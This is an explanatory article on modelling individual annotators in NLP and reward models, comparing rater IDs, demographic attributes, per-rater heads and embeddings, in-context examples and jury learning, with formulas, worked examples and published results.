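# Conditioning models on rater identity and demographics to recover private context

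## Why labels are tied to the person who gave them

Software that filters comments or answers questions learns largely from human judgments. The people who supply these judgments, called raters or annotators, may mark a comment as toxic or harmless, score an email for politeness, or choose the better of two chatbot responses. Raters often disagree, and developers usually merge their answers into one label per item before training. Developers can instead condition on the rater, which means keeping every label separate and giving the model the item along with some information about the person who labeled it. That information may be a rater ID (an arbitrary code that links all labels from one person), observable attributes (recorded facts such as age, gender, race, education or political affiliation), or a profile that the system infers from the rater's earlier choices.

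### From several labels to one

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) found much the same four stages in labelling projects across disciplines. A team first designs the task and writes guidelines. It then picks raters, trains them and collects labels. Next it checks the labels' quality, often by measuring how far raters agree. Finally, it repairs the data or decides what to keep for each item. No single rater labels every item. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each post went to at least three of 18 raters, who together made 86,529 judgments on whether a post was hate speech. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, which uses this corpus, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) name three common ways to combine such judgments into one label per post: majority vote, averaging, and an expert's ruling.

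Combining raters' labels into one obviously hides how much they disagreed. After a majority vote, a post on which raters split two to one looks the same as a post on which all three agreed. An average of 3 on a five-point scale can come from three ratings of 3 or from a 1, a 3 and a 5.

Davani and colleagues describe subtler problems with merging labels by majority vote. In earlier interviews that they cite, raters from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on lived experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such raters are rare on crowd-work platforms, so they would be outvoted on the posts where their experience matters. Merged labels can also contradict each other. If two posts containing the same phrase go to different panels, most of one panel may find the phrase offensive while most of the other does not. The dataset then labels one post hateful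 and the other harmless, even though every rater may have been consistent. Majority voting also treats each judgment as independent, although one person's judgments tend to be related.

That last regularity can be detected only if the dataset includes rater IDs. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) uses these IDs to rank the raters of GoEmotions, a large set of Reddit comments with emotion labels, from the most restrictive to the most expansive in how many emotions they assign, after adjusting for which comments each rater received.

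### Why raters disagree

Different knowledge or values, an ambiguous item, and plain error can all produce the same split vote.

Labels depend partly on what the rater knows. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) found that accuracy varied most on questions that require some grasp of biomedical mechanisms, and that performance on those questions also differed sharply with education. These differences reflected how well people understood the mechanisms and had little to do with opinion. Labels also depend on the rater's values, and when values differ, neither side has to be wrong. Davani and colleagues cite earlier work finding that feminist and anti-racist activists disagree systematically with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech.

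An item can also leave the right label open. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives two examples. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", a rater can reasonably tag Berlin as a place or as an organisation (the government) unless the guidelines settle the matter. The other example is a comment with a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Whether the comment is hateful depends on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal, and better guidelines would not supply that information. Such ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in raters' knowledge, because a rater who recognises the writer's community from the phrasing may resolve a case that stays open for everyone else.

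Harvey and colleagues define error as a failure to follow the instructions. Their interviewees mostly attributed it to tiredness or to shortcuts such as judging sentiment by keywords. Some of this error is random. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters give inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. The keyword shortcut, however, produces systematic error, because a rater who relies on it will make the same mistake whenever the keyword appears.

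How much each source contributes surely varies by task, but *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in comments, offers one direct attempt at a count. Its raters reviewed their disagreements and classified them. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted the differing answers as all correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective. The raters were judging their own work and could see their colleagues' answers, so these results may understate real disagreement.

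Misjudging why raters disagree can cost them their pay. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which managers treated low-agreement labels as errors and rejected the work of large numbers of people, though unclear instructions or unanswerable items more likely caused disagreement on that scale.

### Private context

Private context is whatever a rater knows, has lived through or values that affected a label and is absent from the model's input. With $x$ for the item, $c$ for the private context and $e$ for error, a label is

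$$y = f(x, c, e)$$

Ambiguity is a property of the item and has no separate symbol here. The more ambiguous an item is, the more its label depends on $c$ and $e$. The label hardly depends on them for a plain insult, but it depends on them a great deal for the reclaimed slur.

The idea is a narrower version of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the model in training. That definition also includes noisy and irrational decisions, which count as error here, and facts about the task, such as whether the developer asked for the more helpful or the less harmful response.

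Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that a company trains on customer feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for richer students, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college. The customers' incomes influenced their feedback but aren't recorded in the data.

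A chatbot of this kind learns through a reward model, a model that scores responses so that higher scores match human preferences; the scores then guide training. Developers commonly fit it to pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ of two responses into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

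Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves it towards 0 or 1. Suppose 80% of customers always prefer the response that leaves out the grant, and the other 20% always prefer the one that includes it. A pooled model, trained on everyone's choices without rater IDs, fits a score gap of ln 4, about 1.4, in favour of leaving it out. It would fit the same gap if all customers were alike and each picked that response four times in five. Rater IDs distinguish the two populations by showing whether each customer's choices are consistent or mixed.

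The pooled scores also don't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the others. If the grant information benefits a poor student by ten units and harms a rich one by one unit, its average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so it should stay in, but the response that includes it loses on Borda count.

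Opposed tastes can cancel out when choices are pooled. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two raters who like their coffee at different temperatures. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, the probability of preferring one cup to another is near one half over large ranges of temperature, as if neither rater had a preference. A reward model that assumes all the choices came from one rater matches neither person's taste.

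Models can recover some private context because much of it lasts. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses the phrase "persistent annotator identity" for hidden context that carries over from one choice to the next. When context carries over, a person's other labels are evidence about it, and a rater ID links those labels so that a model can use them. Neural models often turn the ID into a rater embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training that represents one rater. The ID stands in for everything stable about how the person labels, but it doesn't capture a passing mood. Observable attributes are a cruder stand-in, since they can reflect only the context that people with the same attributes tend to share.

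### What identity carries and what attributes carry

Information theory makes the comparison exact. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an answer is: a fair coin toss has one bit, a foregone conclusion none. Mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of one thing on learning another, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, writes as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$. For labels, let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the item, $A$ the rater, and $D$ any attributes fixed by the rater, so that whoever knows $A$ also knows $D$. Then $I(Y;A|X)$ is the number of bits that the rater's identity adds, on average, for someone who already has the item in front of them. It splits in two:

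$$I(Y;A|X) = I(Y;D|X) + I(Y;A|X,D)$$

The proof uses the fact that $A$ determines $D$, so learning the rater's identity is the same as learning identity and attributes together. *Distributed Triangle Detection is Hard in Few Rounds* (2025) lists the chain rule for mutual information in the conditional form needed here. The rule splits the total information into the bits from the attributes and any further bits from identity.

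Mutual information is never negative, so the attributes can never carry more information than identity does. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the general rule and adds that two variables provide the same information if each determines the other. That happens with raters when everyone in the pool has a different combination of attributes, so that a record such as "woman, 40 to 44, Hispanic, college degree" identifies a single rater.

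Take one comment and four raters, each equally likely to be the one who answers. Both members of group G say "toxic". So does one of the two members of group H, while the other says "not toxic", and each of the four always answers the same way. Without any information about the rater, the chance of "toxic" is three in four, and the entropy is

$$-0.75 \log_2 0.75 - 0.25 \log_2 0.25 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

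A rater's identity fully determines the answer, so it carries all 0.81 bits. The group determines the answer for G, but for H the two answers are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the group carries 0.31 bits. The other 0.5 bits are the second term of the equation, the difference between the two members of H that their group cannot explain.

Suppose the dissenter misread the scale, taking 1 to mean "not toxic" when the guidelines defined it as "toxic". All four raters then held the same view of the comment. The figures stay the same because the calculation uses only the pattern of answers, and a systematic error produces the same pattern as a sincere disagreement. Random errors lower the figures. If each rater gave the opposite of their usual answer one time in ten, identity would provide 0.41 bits of information and the group 0.15.

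The example is also a small case of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average holds for its members. Group H says "toxic" half the time, but no member of H says it half the time. In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that group and individual correlations can even have opposite signs. In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −.526 (a later recalculation made it −.46). Among individuals the correlation was .118, so foreign-born people were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

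Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, apply the warning to raters. White raters may be more likely, on average, to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is. They also grant that a group average can be a sensible first guess about a person, which seems right when nothing better is available.

### Predicting a label without knowing the reason

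Three raters might mark the comment with the reclaimed slur as harmless for different reasons. One knows the community and recognises the usage, another thinks slurs are tolerable in casual talk, and the third has the scale backwards. If all three are consistent, a model with rater IDs can predict each of them equally well, so its accuracy doesn't show that their reasons differ. But the developer ought to treat their labels very differently. The first rater's label may deserve more weight than everyone else's, the second's is one view among several, and the third's needs correcting. In the formula, many combinations of $c$ and $e$ lead to the same $y$, so the developer needs further evidence to tell them apart, such as the raters' own explanations.

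### Seen and unseen raters

The meaning of a good prediction also depends on which raters are in the test. A seen-rater test uses new items labelled by raters whose other labels were in the training data. An unseen-rater test uses raters who have no labels in the training data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) call these the instance split and the annotator split in *Beyond Demographics*. A rater ID can help only in a seen-rater test, because the model has not seen any labels linked to a new rater's ID. Attributes could help in both, provided the pattern they reflect holds outside the training pool.

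The four raters show why that proviso matters. Any way of dividing them into two pairs leaves one pair unanimous and the other split, so the pairing always carries 0.31 bits about the label. Groups G and H would carry that much even if the raters had been paired at random. Group membership does predict the label among these four people, but it may not help predict a fifth person's label.

A model can also be given information about a rater it wasn't trained on. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) train on half of the raters and test on the other half, but they can include some of a new rater's own labels in the model's input. They train one version of the model with information about the rater and one without, and measure the usable information by how much it lowers test loss (the penalty for giving the true label a low probability). This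 is about as close as an experiment comes to measuring $I(Y;A|X)$, though the result depends on what the particular model can extract.

Most experiments report simpler scores. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in scale points, between predicted and actual ratings. Macro F1 is used for categories. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that category that are correct with the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. In the toxicity data that Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used, about 70% of labels are "toxic", so a model that always answered "toxic" would be right about 70% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.41.

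For someone who knows the true probabilities, a rater's identity carries at least as much information as their attributes. A model has to learn what each ID means from that one person's labels, and it can easily fit noise when there are few labels. Adding IDs can therefore make predictions worse, as in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), where adding them to a model that already had demographic information raised the mean absolute error from 0.79 to 0.85.

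## A separate output or vector for each rater

Davani and colleagues (2021) gave each rater a separate output layer so that a model could learn what each rater ID means. Deng, Zhang and colleagues gave each rater a vector instead in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023). Xu and Jurgens trace separate outputs to Cohn and Specia, who in 2013 treated modeling each rater of machine translations as a separate but related task, and rater vectors to 2021 work by Kocoń and colleagues. Both designs are now used mostly as baselines, but their results still show how many labels a person has to give before a model learns much about them.

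### One output layer per rater

Davani and colleagues built all their models on BERT-base, a language model that turns a text into 768 numbers, or features. An output layer converts the features into a probability for each label. Their baseline has one output layer, trained on the majority vote, and they compared it with three ways of keeping each rater's labels separate.

The ensemble has a complete copy of BERT for each rater, trained only on that rater's labels. The multi-label model has one copy of BERT and one output layer, which gives the probability that each rater would say yes. The multi-task model also shares one copy of BERT, but each rater has a separate head, a small layer that scores both labels and turns the scores into probabilities.

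Training the multi-task model means minimising

$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} -\log p_j(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $A_i$ is the set of raters who labelled it, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label, and $p_j$ is the probability that head $j$ gives to that label. The inner sum includes only the raters who labelled the item. If raters 2, 7 and 11 labelled a post, then of the 18 heads, training on that post updates only those three. Every label updates the shared BERT layers, so a rater with few labels still benefits from the other raters' labels.

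With yes-or-no labels, the multi-label and multi-task models can express the same predictions, because a two-label head's prediction depends only on the difference between its two scores. Any difference in performance between the two models must therefore come from training.

On the Gab Hate Corpus, all 18 heads predict a label for every test post, including the heads of raters who never saw it. Davani and colleagues compared the majority of these predictions with the majority of the real labels, of which there were usually three. The multi-task model had an F1 of 59.5, against 57.3 for the baseline, 56.9 for the multi-label model and 53.5 for the ensemble. One training run took 22 minutes for the multi-task model and 158 for the ensemble. The multi-task model and the baseline disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the multi-task model matched the majority label on about 65% of them. Most of the posts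 it got right were harmless ones that the baseline had flagged, many of them containing slurs or the names of social groups.

The multi-task model scored 63.2 on individual raters' labels, more than two points above the ensemble and the multi-label model. But the experiment includes no baseline score on those labels, so it can't show whether heads predict a particular person's labels better than the majority vote does.

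GoEmotions was harder. Its 82 raters gave about 2,400 labels each on average, but 29 had fewer than 1,000 in the training set, and six of those had fewer than 100. The team trained a yes-or-no model for each of six rare emotions. Fear makes up 1.6% of labels on average, so a rater with 100 labels has probably marked it once or twice, and some heads had no positive examples. With all raters included, the multi-task model predicted the majority label better than the baseline for joy and sadness and worse for the other four emotions. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four emotions and worse on disgust and joy. The gaps are no bigger than the variation between training runs, so neither model has a reliable lead.

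Separate heads also provide a measure of uncertainty. If a share $p$ of the heads predict "hate", the variance of their predictions is $p(1-p)$, which runs from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 at an even split. Davani and colleagues found that this variance correlated better with the variance of the real labels than two standard measures taken from the baseline did: the probability the baseline gives its answer, and how much that answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. This held for the Gab posts and all six emotions, except joy in the full dataset.

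The correlation on the Gab posts was only about 0.47, though, perhaps partly because three real labels can produce only two values of variance, 0 and 2/9. A model trained to predict disagreement from the text alone, without rater IDs, also did about as well as the heads. So a model can predict that people will disagree about a post without rater IDs, but it needs them to predict who will take which side.

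### Too few labels for a head

A head for a yes-or-no label has 768 × 2 weights and 2 constants, or 1,538 parameters. The Gab raters averaged 4,807 labels each, but crowdsourced pools tend to have many more raters who each give far fewer labels. The toxicity data that Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used came from 5,002 raters, who typically gave about 20 labels each. One head per rater would require 7.7 million parameters.

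A computer can easily store that many parameters, since BERT-base already has 110 million. But 20 labels are too few to determine 1,538 parameters. A linear layer on 768 features can reproduce any set of answers to 20 texts, even random ones, unless the features of one text are a weighted combination of the others'. A perfect fit to a rater's training labels is therefore no evidence of how that rater will label the next text.

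### One vector per rater

With a rater embedding, most of the learning happens in layers that all raters share. If each rater has a vector of 32 numbers, 5,002 raters need about 160,000 numbers, one forty-eighth of what the heads need. The shared layers can use all 100,000 or so labels to learn how each number should affect a prediction. One number might come to represent strictness about swearing. The model then needs a rater's own 20 labels only to place that person on scales it has largely learned from other raters.

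Deng and colleagues used longer vectors, with 768 numbers each for BERT-base, and gave every rater two of them. The first, an ID embedding, starts with random values that training adjusts to fit the rater's labels. The second, a history embedding, comes from the rater's other labels. (Their own terms are "annotator embedding" and "annotation embedding".) Each possible label $l$ has a learned vector $v_l$, and the history embedding is the average

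$$n = \frac{1}{|K|-1} \sum_{k \in K,\, k \neq \kappa} v_{l(k)}$$

where $K$ is the set of training items the rater labelled, $l(k)$ is the label they gave item $k$, and $\kappa$ is the current item. Leaving out the current item keeps its label from giving away the answer. In testing, the average covers all of the rater's training labels.

This average records how often a rater used each label, but not which texts received it. With two labels, every history embedding lies on the straight line between the two label vectors. Deng and colleagues saw such a spectrum in MultiDomain Agreement, a set of tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 election and Covid-19 that raters marked as offensive or not. The spectrum might reflect political beliefs, as they suggested, but averaging two vectors would produce a line regardless of what the raters believe.

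The model then decides how much the rater should matter for the text at hand. For the ID embedding $a$, it computes

$$\alpha = (W_s s)^\top (W_a a)$$

where $s$ is the average of the text's word embeddings and $W_s$ and $W_a$ are learned matrices shared by all raters. The result is a single number. The model multiplies $a$ by it and adds the product to the embedding of a marker at the start of the text, whose final encoding determines the predicted label. It treats the history embedding the same way, with a matrix of its own. A rater's vector can thus count heavily on one text and hardly at all on another, and because the addition comes before BERT's main layers, those layers can combine the rater with the wording.

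Deng and colleagues say the added parameters make up less than 1% of the model. But their formula gives about 2.9 million for their largest pool, 1,481 raters, which is 2.6% of BERT-base. A separate five-label head for each of these raters would need 5.7 million parameters in total.

They tested the embeddings on eight datasets. The table shows the percentage of individual labels that BERT-base predicted correctly on new items, for raters who were in the training data. The "commonest label" column shows the accuracy of ignoring the text and always guessing the label that the rater used most.

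| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Commonest label | Text only | Text + history embedding | Text + ID embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends QIA (indirect answers) | 3 | 1,873 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
| Pejorative (insulting words) | 3 | 724 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| HS-Brexit (abuse) | 6 | 952 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensiveness) | 819 | 60 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
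| GoEmotions (four broad groups) | 82 | 2,361 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Humor (funnier of two texts) | 1,059 | 133 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| CommitmentBank (what a text implies) | 496 | 24 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Sentiment Analysis | 1,481 | 41 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 |

The embeddings couldn't have helped much on Friends QIA, where raters gave different labels to only four of about 5,600 items. On Pejorative, where raters disagreed on 76 of 932 items, the embeddings lowered performance by about two points with BERT-base and around ten with RoBERTa-base, a similar language model. The extra parameters seem mostly to have fitted noise, since there was so little disagreement to explain.

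The gain is by far the largest on Sentiment Analysis, where using both embeddings raised the score further, to 64.6. In one example, four raters scored a sentence about age discrimination −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four, while the model with both embeddings got three of them right. But on this dataset, guessing each rater's most common label outperforms the text-only model. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which part of the scale each person favours, which helps prediction but captures little of that person's perspective.

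Using both embeddings didn't always help. On Humor, it lowered the score to 53.9, below the text-only model's. Writing the rater's ID in front of the text was worse still, lowering the score by ten points on MultiDomain Agreement and eight on Sentiment Analysis. The embeddings brought no real gain for raters absent from training.

### Heads and vectors on the same data

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) directly compares giving each rater a separate output head with giving each rater a vector. It also reports how well a majority-vote model predicts individual labels, the comparison missing from the Gab experiment. The paper's own system, AART, adds a rater's vector $f(a)$ to the text encoder's output $e(x)$ and passes the sum to a classification layer shared by all raters.

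AART's training loss has three parts. The first is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the label the rater chose. The second penalises long rater vectors, which keeps a rater with few labels close to the average rater. The third, a contrastive loss, pulls two raters' vectors together when the raters give the same text the same label and pushes them apart when the labels differ.

If the shared layer is linear, with weights $W$ and constants $b$, then

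$$W(e(x) + f(a)) + b = We(x) + b + Wf(a)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the text, so in a two-label task the 768 numbers in a rater's vector have the same effect as a single number that makes the rater stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every text. Twenty labels can give a rough estimate of that number. But the model can't represent a rater who recognises a reclaimed slur as harmless and is strict about everything else, and recognising the slur as harmless is the kind of private context that makes a rater's label valuable.

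The team reported two scores. Rater-level F1 is the average of the raters' individual macro F1 scores, so a rater with five labels counts as much as one with 500. Pooled F1 counts every label equally.

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Score | Majority-vote model | Heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 819 | 60 | Rater-level | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | | | Pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
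| Irony | 74 | 192 | Rater-level | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | | | Pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxicity (racial bias) | 334 | 35 | Rater-level | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | | | Pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Heads beat the majority-vote model on pooled F1 in all three datasets but lost to it on rater-level F1. They predicted labels well for raters who had labelled a lot and poorly for the rest. On MultiDomain Agreement, accuracy for the quarter of raters with the fewest labels differed from everyone else's by 0.14 with heads and by 0.06 with AART. Heads came closest to AART on the irony dataset, where nearly every rater gave around 200 labels. Their pooled F1 there was slightly higher than AART's, but by less than the variation between runs.

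Mokhberian and colleagues also added artificial raters to see what the vectors captured. Eight always gave the majority label and eight always gave a different one, and after training the two groups' vectors were clearly separate. Real raters' vectors also varied with how often they agreed with the majority. This separation doesn't mean AART could predict the labels of the raters who always disagreed, because a constant shift in strictness can't reverse someone's judgment on every text.

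Later designs adapt more of the model to each rater. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. Its baselines include AART and the embeddings of Deng and colleagues. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the hypernetwork generates a small set of adjustments to the language model for each rater, so the system doesn't have to store a separate embedding for everyone. Other researchers added demographics by combining them with rater embeddings or by giving the heads extra layers for groups of raters.

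### Heads for raters who agree

Davani and colleagues had suggested another remedy for thin data: group raters who label alike and give each group one head. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Majority Voting* (May 2026). They measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the items both had labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They subtracted the result from 1 to get a distance and sorted raters into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. They then trained each group's head on the group's majority label for each item.

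In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 raters gave 7,982 labels and another only 676. Clustering produced three groups with 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 labels. That helps the least active raters, but one group still has far less data than the others. The number of groups equals the smallest number of labels on any item, which was three in nearly every dataset, so it has little to do with how many viewpoints exist.

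The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but clustering applied to only 15 of the datasets, because in most of the others the same few people had labelled everything. Heads for clusters scored higher than heads for individuals on 11 of those 15. Comparisons with the majority-vote model are less trustworthy. Its macro F1 was 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and 47.4 on English hate speech. A model that always picks the most common label would score almost exactly the same, so the majority-vote model's training probably failed on these datasets.

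Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label. Their results suggest that clustering makes heads easier to train, but do not show whether a group's head predicts its individual members better than a pooled model would.

### Past labels in the prompt

With a large language model, a developer can avoid training a head or vector for each rater. The developer can put some texts the rater has already labeled in the prompt, with their labels, and ask the model to predict how that rater would label a new text. Unlike a history embedding, the prompt preserves which text received which label.

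The two best systems in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition worked this way. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports the results for four datasets. The winner, Sorensen and Choi's Opt-ICL, used a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with frequent disagreement and then on each competition dataset. Its prompts included as many of the rater's labels as would fit. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li et al., 2025), used ten examples per rater, and the paper compares ways of choosing them.

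On sarcasm ratings from 872 people, Opt-ICL's predictions were off by 16% of the scale on average, against 24% for always guessing the most frequent rating. Irony was harder to predict. On labels from 506 raters, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, Ignatev and colleagues' system 30.0%, and always guessing the most frequent label 31.6%. Only Opt-ICL's lead over that guess was statistically significant. The nine languages in the irony data seem at least as likely a cause of the difficulty as the large number of raters, which Leonardelli and colleagues suggest, because the sarcasm data had more raters and fewer labels from each.

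Two systems that gave their trained models special tokens or other encoded information about the rater did worse than the constant guess on both of these datasets. A BERT-based system trained on pairs of texts and raters came first on the two smaller datasets, which each had 500 items and the same four raters. Those raters had also written explanations for their labels, and the leading systems used the explanations as input, so the scores don't show how much knowing the rater's identity helps on its own.

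Opt-ICL tested that more directly by removing parts of its system. Including the rater's own examples produced large gains across the datasets, while demographic information made almost no difference. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't measure how well any system performs on new raters.

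## Jury learning for toxic comments

A website must either keep a comment or remove it, so even if a model predicted every rater's label perfectly, the site would still have to decide what to do when raters disagree. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers explicitly choose whose predicted labels should count. The developer fills the twelve seats of a simulated jury, for example with six women and six men, and the system predicts how raters who fit those descriptions would judge the comment. The team built the system on a dataset in which 17,280 people rated the toxicity of social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with most people rating 20 comments each.

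### From a comment to a predicted rating

BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a list of features. Each rater has an embedding of 32 numbers, and so does each group, such as "Black", "liberal" or "parent". A group's embedding is trained on the labels of everyone in the group, which helps when individuals have given few labels. The rater's own embedding captures how that person differs from their groups.

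The model joins all of these numbers into one vector, $x_0$, and passes it to a Deep & Cross Network. This design comes from recommender systems, which predict, for instance, how a viewer will rate a film. A film usually has ratings from other viewers, though, whereas nobody has rated a new comment, so the prediction has to rely on the text. The network's cross layers multiply features together. In the version that comes with TensorFlow Recommenders, the software library the team used, each layer computes

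$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_l$ and $b_l$ are learned. One layer can multiply a feature of the text by a feature of the rater, and three layers allow products of up to four features. The model can therefore lower one rater's predicted rating for a reclaimed slur and leave their other ratings alone, which AART can't do with a linear output layer.

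Three ordinary layers and an output layer then predict the rating as a single number. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The team trained everything together for two passes through the data, then froze BERTweet and trained the rest for eight more, because BERT-type models start to overfit after a few passes while the new embeddings need more.

### From twelve ratings to a verdict

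For each seat, the system randomly draws a rater who fits the description and predicts that person's rating. It averages the twelve predictions, then repeats the process with new draws until it has 100 juries. The final score is the median of the 100 averages, and a score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic. The split among the juries, such as 85 to 15, also indicates how uncertain the result is. Taking the median limits the effect of a few raters whom the model predicts badly. As Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, it helps much less when an error affects most jurors at once, as could happen if the model misses a comment's sarcasm.

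Suppose someone tells another user to "go back to the nursing home". In this invented example, the model's average predicted rating is 0.6 for raters under 35, 1.5 for those aged 35 to 64 and 2.0 for those aged 65 or over.

| | Average predicted rating | Seats, young jury | Seats, equal jury | Seats, smallest change to the young jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0.6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 35 to 64 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
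| 65 or over | 2.0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Jury average | | 0.83 | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| Verdict | | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

Only the jury seats change between columns, while the comment and the trained model stay the same. In the last column, seven of the twelve jurors come from the group that averages 0.6, so most of the jury would probably call the comment harmless. The verdict is still "toxic" because the other five jurors' higher ratings raise the average. Jury learning takes a majority vote when labels are yes or no but averages ratings, so strong feelings count for more with ratings.

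The example also shows that individual predictions may add little to the verdict when the developer assigns seats by group. The median of 100 random juries will usually be close to the average of the group means, weighted by seats, and a model without rater IDs could get that number about right. Individual predictions do show how much juries with the same composition vary, and they matter a great deal if the developer gives seats to particular people, which the system also allows.

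The table's last column is a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in composition that reverses the verdict. If group $k$ now has $p_k$ seats and a predicted rating of $s_k$, the system looks for new whole numbers of seats $p_k^*$ that solve

$$\min \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1, \quad p_k^* \ge 0$$

Moving two seats from the youngest group to the oldest would also reverse the verdict in the example, but the squared changes in seats add up to 2² + 2² = 8. Moving one seat to each of the older groups instead gives 2² + 1² + 1² = 6, so it counts as the smaller change under the formula, even though both changes replace two jurors. A user whose comment the site removed could look at the counterfactual jury to see how much the decision depended on who was on the jury.

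Gordon and colleagues also describe conditional juries, whose composition depends on the comment. In one of their examples, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". Many comments about women contain no such hashtag, so a working system would need a better way to tell whom a comment is about.

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) gives some idea of how much mistakes in identifying the targeted group reduce performance. Its system uses weights instead of jury seats. The weights set how much each group of raters counts when a comment targets a given group, and the developer can change them after training. In the experiments, only raters from the targeted group counted, so only Asian raters decided on comments about Asian people.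 The system's macro F1 was 0.65 when human raters had marked the target and 0.59 when software detected it.

Gupta and colleagues use group membership but not rater IDs, partly to protect raters' privacy. Their system clearly beat a model that had the rater's group written into the text. That model scored 0.55 with human-marked targets. They didn't compare their system with jury learning or any other model that uses rater IDs, so it isn't clear how much accuracy they gave up for the added privacy.

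### What the ablation can and cannot show

Gordon and colleagues tested their predictions on 24,545 labels for 5,000 new comments. The labels came from 11,262 raters, about two each, leaving a typical rater with around 18 for training. The researchers also ran an ablation, removing rater IDs to see how much the IDs contributed. The mean absolute error was 0.90 for a pooled model based on BERTweet, 0.81 for the jury model without rater IDs, and 0.61 for the full model with groups and IDs.

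A rater's identity therefore carries a lot of information that their groups don't. The ablation can't show whether groups add anything once the model has IDs, because it didn't include a model with IDs and no groups. A rater's identity determines their attributes, so with enough labels, IDs alone should do as well as the full model. With only 18 labels per person, group embeddings may well help. *Beyond Demographics*, by Orlikowski and colleagues, tested IDs and attributes separately and found that IDs helped much more.

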